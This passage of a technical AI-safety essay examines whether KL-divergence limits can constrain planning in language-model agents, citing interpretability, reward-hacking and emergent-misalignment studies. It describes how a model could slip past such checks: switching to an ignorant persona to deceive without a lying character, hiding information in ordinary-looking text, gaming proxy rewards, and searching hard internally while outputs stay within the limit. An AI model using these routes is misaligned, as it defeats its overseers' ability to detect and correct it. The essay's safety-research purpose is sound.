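The 12 orders are the hardest case. Suppose they are for machines that accept only their maker's spare parts, so a factory that buys all 12 from A depends on A for a decade. A planner that identifies these orders can ensure that A gets all of them with a divergence of 8.3 nats. An agent that always bought 12 batches of stationery from A would diverge from the base model by the same amount but change nothing important. The limit treats the two agents alike because it restricts only how unlikely the chosen outcome can be under the base model. The agent can still choose among equally unlikely outcomes, and a better planner will find more consequential ones. The planning therefore affects the world even though the limit on outputs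 holds exactly.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Researchers have most closely studied whether language models plan internally, without writing the plan down, in rhyming verse. A model can write the second line of a couplet freely and look for a rhyme at the last word, or it can choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Both methods could produce the same couplet, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell which one it used.

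Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They used a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had shaped the words leading up to it. When they suppressed the features for both words and injected "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 random poems, injecting a different word made the line end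 with that word 70% of the time.

The model looked ahead one line, or about seven words. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either their method missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-up (backward planning). Finding a future word in the model's internal state is not enough, because a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable but needs no plan. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" over "a" depends on already representing "accountant".

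The tests covered five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct "an" answers less likely, and multiplying those features by five improved the answers that had been wrong. In a similar test with "is" and "are", smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The planning in these tests reached only a word or two ahead.

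On couplets, the Qwen models planned less. Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line and measured whether the second line switched to the new rhyme. Larger models switched about 40% of the time, while they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words before the rhyme fit the new ending no better than the old one. The internal evidence suggests that near the end of the second line, the model retrieves the rhyme from the end of the first, so it doesn't need to choose a word early. A few couplets did involve features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night", which may be the beginnings of a planning mechanism.

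*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes a plan that researchers can read from one that the model uses. It tests for use by replacing the internal state at the line break with the state from a run that has a different rhyme, then checking whether the ending changes. In all three model families tested, information about the coming rhyme was readable at the line break, and more clearly so in larger models. Only Google's Gemma-3-27B used that information, while every other model continued to rely on the rhyming word of the first line. The paper traced about 90% of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads.

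*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found a clearer negative result in four smaller open models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole internal state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Steering the model with a word at the line break usually made the new line start with that word, without changing the rhyme. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it. He searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, which could miss a plan stored in another form, but the replacement test doesn't depend on those features.

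Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What's the plan?*. Based on 23 models, they claim that planning is universal in language models with at least one billion parameters. They computed the average difference in internal state between lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This redirected the rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without the intervention, and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When steered towards words like "light", Gemma2 9B replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

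Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues tried both the line break and the last word of the first line, and kept whichever position worked best. Changing the last word's representation would redirect both a model that plans and one that only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme. Their stronger evidence comes from a test in which they removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model complete the second line again. The original rhyme returned more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words led towards it. Hanna and Ameisen ran a corresponding test on couplets they had steered to a new rhyme and found little such effect.

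The evidence for the longest-range planning, over a paragraph or more, comes from written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models biased towards a wrong answer often write explanations that justify it. Maar and colleagues take this as planning, because the answer must already influence the model when it writes the explanation leading to it.

None of these experiments tested whether a hidden goal guides a long series of actions. The models they used are also much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. In several of the results, planning increased with model size, so failing to find it in small models is weak evidence about large ones.

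### Does training favour inner search?

Some theorists expect training to produce models that search internally. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that searching for a good policy can be simpler to encode than the policy itself. For example, the rule "try the legal moves and pick the one that leads to the best position" is much shorter than a list of good moves for every position.

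*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that the argument is based on a program's length and ignores its running time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is sorted, which takes about 2.4 quintillion shuffles on average for 20 items. A neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory for each output, which the essay estimates at roughly 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any steps or memory used to compare options are unavailable for a better set of learned responses. On this view, training should produce bundles of rules of thumb more often than search.

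The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where there are few alternatives to search because there are no regularities to learn. The argument also doesn't apply to control, and the author accepts that a sufficiently capable controller could be as lethal as a searcher.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose views the essay criticizes, objected that the essay defines search too narrowly. He defines it as any general method that takes a description of a problem and returns a plan, and he argued that good methods rarely list the options. People working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and he thought a network could learn to do the same within its budget. The essay's author answered that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, which is hardly search. Another commenter expected networks to learn a mixture,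 using rules of thumb to make search much more efficient.

Much of this dispute is over a word, but part of it is substantive. If Wentworth is right, a model could acquire one general method and apply it to any goal, so a small change of goal could redirect the whole ability. If the essay is right, competence is tied to the situations in which the model learned it. Neither position implies that the model would optimize only mildly. The essay's own example, the program AlphaStar, plays the strategy game StarCraft at a superhuman level, probably without comparing many options before it acts.

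A language model can also search for a plan by writing out its reasoning. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that a powerful search is unlikely within one forward pass, the fixed computation that produces a single token, because a pass has no loops. But each token becomes input to later passes, so a model that reasons for thousands of tokens can propose a plan, check it and try another. This search happens in the output, so a limit on total divergence applies to it as long as the developer counts the reasoning toward the total. The post also says a model might hide information for its later passes in ordinary-looking text.

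Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than prediction does. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is given the correct "an" and continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, whereas a model trained on its own outputs must continue from its mistakes. If they are right, planning could increase during the very training that a KL penalty is supposed to restrain, and the penalty would reflect that increase only where the outputs changed.

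### Does the character plan, or the network?

A character in a story can plan without its author sharing the plan, and an author can steer a story towards an ending that no character intends. Marks and colleagues ask which of these cases a language model resembles. Their persona selection model treats a chatbot as one character among many. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

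At one extreme is the view that the network itself has alien goals and only plays the assistant. Alignment researchers call such a network a shoggoth. At the other extreme, close to janus's account, the network is like an operating system, and all the agency belongs to the characters it runs. Marks and colleagues also describe positions in between. One is that a simple mechanism picks which character to use, and so pursues an aim that none of the characters has. Another is that the network writes a story with its own direction, in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt.

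Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most agency to belong to characters. First, later training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already had. Second, a network that can already simulate goal-driven people can easily fit the training by adapting one of those characters. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more training after pretraining. Agency can also develop without a character to build on, since networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have mastered chess and Go without any human examples.

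A small divergence from the base model doesn't support the first reason, because output probabilities don't measure how much new computation the training built. A network with its own goals that imitated the assistant perfectly would have zero divergence from a network with no goals, just as the two chess programs have zero divergence from each other.

The behavioural evidence is mixed. Outside a conversation format, trained models mostly write like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as text inside a data file and completed the file. This is hard to reconcile with a network that pursues its own goals everywhere. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed a text in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant's next task is a probability puzzle (heads) or helping to poison a city's water (tails). The model gave heads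 88% and tails 1%, while its base model typically gave them about equal probability across many versions of the test.

Counting only those two outcomes, the shift is about 0.63 nats on a single word. It happened in the user's part of the conversation, which assistant training doesn't target, so a developer who measured divergence only on the assistant's replies would have missed it. Several explanations fit. The network may have acquired the assistant's preferences or learned to write stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer, or the assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think any of their observations settles the dispute.

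A character can know less than the network that generates it, as with Andreas's physics novice. In a small case study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company describes as preliminary, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. In character, the model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly without the instruction or when told to answer as a graduate student. In the preschool case, features linked to young children had strengthened an internal "I don't know" response.

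This gap allows a kind of deception in which no character lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the network could learn a dishonest version of Alice, or it could write as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If the base model would have answered those questions as Bob one time in ten, the switch adds at most 2.3 nats of divergence to each of those answers and none to the others. If one question in 10,000 is about the Olympics, the average divergence is at most 0.00023 nats. Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so a search for signs of a lying character would find nothing.

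## Which constraints would bound a simulated agent better?

Researchers have designed constraints that address most of the weaknesses of a KL limit, but developers can apply only the simplest of them to a language model today. One proposal changes the reference model, another limits the outcomes an agent reaches, and a third would limit how hard the agent searches. Researchers have tested only cruder defences on language models, and the ordinary KL penalty does well among them.

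### A reference model that takes the lowest estimate

An agent trained with a KL penalty against an ordinary imitator can exploit any probability the imitator gives to actions its demonstrators never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes keeping the penalty but measuring divergence from a more pessimistic imitator. The imitator's design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It starts with a large collection of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the demonstrator's actions. At each step it considers only the models still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

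Suppose three models of an office clerk are still plausible, with equal weights.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the email | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Forward it | 10% | 10% | 20% | 13.3% | 10% |
| Delete it | 0% | 5% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, so an agent could delete the email with certainty at a divergence of 4.1 nats. The pessimistic imitator never deletes the email on its own and asks for help 10% of the time.

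If the clerk's true policy is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerk does. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase the agent's divergence from it, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the clerk. If the clerk would never delete an email, no agent at a finite divergence from the imitator will either. The theorem about agents that wait for an unprecedented event also no longer applies. A model in which the clerk starts maximizing money in 2030 may still be plausible, but it can't raise the imitator's probability for any action above the clerk's as long as the true model is plausible too.

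A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The chance that the true model ever stops counting as plausible is at most α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that chance is at most 1%.

Cohen and colleagues tried the imitator on a toy problem in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The demonstrator says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, so there are 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client leaves if the recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the demonstrator's. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked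 for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. The clients needed about 12,300 recommendations per run, so the imitator made 96% of them alone.

The general theorems guarantee much less than this. One of them bounds the sum over all time steps of the cubed probability of asking for help. If the half-million models start with equal weights, the bound for the toy problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask for help at every step for 10⁵⁰ steps without violating it.

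Nobody can yet build such an imitator for language. Developers train language models to minimize their average prediction loss, so the result is closer to the "average" column than the "lowest" one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that an ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but doesn't endorse this where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same text by the same method probably share many errors. If ten of them all give deletion a probability of at least 0.1%, their minimum is also at least 0.1%, and an agent can make deletion certain with a divergence of at most 6.9 nats.

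The proof also requires the true demonstrator to be in the collection, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. It also requires α to be well below a prior weight that nobody knows. If α is too low, the plausible models may disagree so much that every action gets a probability of zero. Every policy is then infinitely far from the reference, so the agent must be allowed to do nothing and wait for a person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also acknowledges that the constraint could limit how far an agent can surpass people.

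Pessimism removes only the probability that imitation adds by mistake. If the demonstrators are all the authors on the internet, and one text in 1,000 has a thief as its main character, an accurate pessimistic imitator will eventually give the thief a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Selecting the thief would then still take only about 6.9 nats of divergence. The method therefore needs demonstrations from people the developer trusts, which are much scarcer than internet text.

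A KL limit measured from the pessimistic imitator still allows rare disasters, as any limit on average divergence does. Capping each output's probability at a fixed multiple of the imitator's would fix this, because no output could then be more than that many times as likely as it would be from the trusted people.

### Limiting outcomes instead of actions

Small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetic patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy learned to give doses only slightly smaller than a standard policy would, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

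They therefore propose penalizing divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. Penalizing divergence in this distribution directly penalizes unusual glucose levels.

Part of the reason for the advantage is that the action penalty in their comparison averages the divergence over steps, so the penalty can stay small while the total divergence grows. A tight limit on total divergence would have restrained the insulin policy too, because the patients' glucose levels can't diverge by more than the whole sequence of doses does. But it would also restrict harmless differences in the timing of doses, whereas a limit on outcomes can tightly constrain glucose and only loosely constrain everything else.

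The second change is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 )

A chi-squared limit bounds rare events much more tightly than a KL limit does. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the trusted distribution. A model that produces it half the time can have a KL divergence of only about 10 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 250 million. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of 22,025 and produces the event at most about 0.002% of the time. Any other policy with that chi-squared divergence can produce it at most about 0.5% of the time, compared with 52% under a 10-nat KL limit.

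Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy reaches. Reward hacking means that training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference. They prove that, in units of standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

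With r at 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. With a chi-squared divergence of 100, even a proxy gain of 5 doesn't guarantee any true gain, because the bound subtracts 6 from the proxy gain. The proof doesn't cover policies that reach states the reference never reaches.

They tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic setting, a few automated cars earn reward for average speed, which they can raise by blocking motorway on-ramps. In the pandemic setting, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot can make all the tomatoes appear watered by standing in a sprinkler. For chatbots, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

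| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

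Every penalty, including the ordinary KL penalty on actions, prevented the collapse that happened without one. But on the glucose and pandemic tasks, the action penalty did little more than return the reference policy. The occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible improvement for glucose and about a tenth of it for the pandemic. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess. The occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a guess is more likely to succeed with them.

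The chatbot result doesn't show whether penalizing outcomes works better than penalizing actions, because when a chatbot writes a single answer, that answer is both the action and the outcome. The small advantage in that experiment comes from using chi-squared divergence and is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

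Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the same definition of a proxy but train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. This strengthens the guarantee, which rises from 0.38 to 0.46 in the example with r at 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments, and find that robustness depends heavily on estimating occupancy accurately.

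The ratio of two policies' probabilities of reaching a state is hard to estimate when the state is rare. Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the reference policy's, and convert its output into an estimate of the ratio. If a state appears in none of a million samples from the reference policy, those samples give little basis for telling whether its true rate is one in ten million or one in a trillion.

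Another difficulty with language agents is that their state is the whole text so far, which almost never repeats, so a developer would have to choose a summary of it to compare. In the factory example, a tight limit on "which company makes the factory's machines" would distinguish the 12 orders that matter from 12 orders of stationery, but the developer would need to know in advance that this outcome mattered.

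### Defences during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and their co-authors tested several practical constraints on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned two open assistant models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, of which they used 5,400 for training. They compared five kinds of defence:

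- A KL penalty on divergence from the original assistant, which they measured on the fine-tuning examples themselves.
- A penalty on the distance between the two models' internal activations.
- Steering with a persona vector. They added an "evil" direction to the model's internal state during training and removed it afterwards, so that the weights had less reason to change in that direction.
- Inoculation prompting. During training, the instructions told the model that it was an evil, malicious assistant, and they left this out at test time.
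- Interleaving, which mixed in 5% harmless conversations. In the refined version, they chose conversations that deliberately misaligned models rated much less probable than the aligned model did, and left out refusals.

They then asked each model 24 general questions many times and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers for alignment and coherence. They also tested each model on held-out questions from its training subject. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

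| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions, 7B | Misaligned answers in training subject, 7B | Incoherent answers to general questions, 7B | Misaligned answers to general questions, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Activation distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | not reported |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
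| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 4.5% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 5.2% |
| Interleaving, refined | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 4.5% |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by more than 90% in both models, and in the smaller one it produced the most coherent answers. This is the best direct evidence that limiting divergence can restrain a change of character in a language model. The penalty also lowered the rate of harmful answers in the training subject. Kaczér and colleagues count this against it, because in their setting a good defence lets customers teach a model whatever narrow behaviour they want. For someone who wants to prevent harm, the lower rate is an advantage.

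The result depends on the strength of the penalty. For medical advice, a coefficient of 0.03 lowered misalignment on general questions from 19.8% to 10.3% but left harmful medical answers as common as before. A coefficient of 0.1 lowered general misalignment to 1.6% and harmful medical answers to 35.8%, and 0.3 lowered them to zero and 6.6%. The researchers report these coefficients rather than the resulting divergence, so the results don't show how many nats the change of character needed. Most scores come from a single training run. Two results for the same KL setting on legal advice were 2.2% and 3.0%, a small difference compared with the 25.3% without a defence.

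The penalty also prevented some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested arithmetic with altered symbols. In one version, "+" means multiply, so "4 + 2" equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from 0–1% to 30–38%. The KL penalty kept accuracy at its starting level, a problem none of the other defences had. The original model gives nearly all its probability to the usual answer, so the right answer under the new rules counts as a large divergence, just as a bad character would.

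On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the KL penalty did not hurt accuracy, which rose from zero to 44.6%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. So a penalty can let a model learn some things it couldn't do before. It blocks answers to which the original model gives very low probability, and new skills differ in how many such answers they require.

A smaller experiment used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a coefficient of 1. Steering with the evil persona vector at full strength lowered accuracy to 38.3%. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers while the vector is active, which may explain why a defence that works well on prepared examples failed here. The experiment measured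 only learning, so it doesn't show whether the penalty prevents misalignment during reinforcement learning.

The evidence for divergence limits also depends on the reference model, which here was a finished assistant that already behaved well. A penalty that kept a model close to its base model instead would also keep it close to the other characters the base model can write as. The penalty works only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo's group that the misalignment spreads again after a little further training without it. All the tests of misalignment used answers to questions, not long tasks.

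### Softening the planner

None of these constraints limits how hard an agent searches for a plan. Some alignment researchers want to build that limit into the planner, so that it searches only as hard as the reliability of its goal estimate justifies.

Suppose a planner draws ordinary business plans and estimates the profit of each, and that its estimates for past plans were off by $100 on average. If it picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f, the average error among those plans is at most $100/f, by the same reasoning that limits a quantilizer's expected harm. Suppose the estimated profit averages $15,000 in the top 10% of plans and $18,000 in the top 1%.

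| Average error on ordinary plans | Guaranteed average profit, top 10% | Guaranteed average profit, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| $20 | $14,800 | $16,000 |

With the larger error, the planner should stop at the top 10%. With the smaller one, it can search harder. If the planner also tracks which estimates are uncertain, the best policy may avoid the highest-scoring plans, because they are the most likely to be ranked highly by mistake. This approach provides a way to choose the fraction, which the quantilizer leaves open. But it allows much search only when the estimate of the goal is very accurate, and the error must be measured on plans like the ones the planner will consider, so past plans can't be used to estimate the error on a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

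The planner also has to soften its optimization over a long plan as a whole, because limits on separate steps multiply over the plan. It can choose a distribution over complete plans and then draw the steps one at a time, each conditional on the earlier ones. This preserves the limit on the complete plan if the planner can estimate how the remaining steps are likely to turn out.

These steps are easy to apply when a developer writes the planner. For example, a program that asks a language model for 1,000 plans and scores them can pick from the top 100 instead of taking the best. If a model searches in its written reasoning, a developer can at least read any candidates it writes down, but the model may not list or score them explicitly.

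Inside a network, the developer would have to find the candidates, their scores and the place where the network compares them. The experiments on rhymes found features for a planned word, but nothing like a general-purpose score that a developer could make less decisive. A network that acts as a controller may have no such score.

Developers could try to train a network to search more softly. A natural objective is the one used in KL-penalized reinforcement learning, with a distribution of ordinary plans as the reference. At the optimum, the network's plans follow the desired softened distribution. But the objective constrains only outputs, so a network could satisfy it while still searching hard internally.
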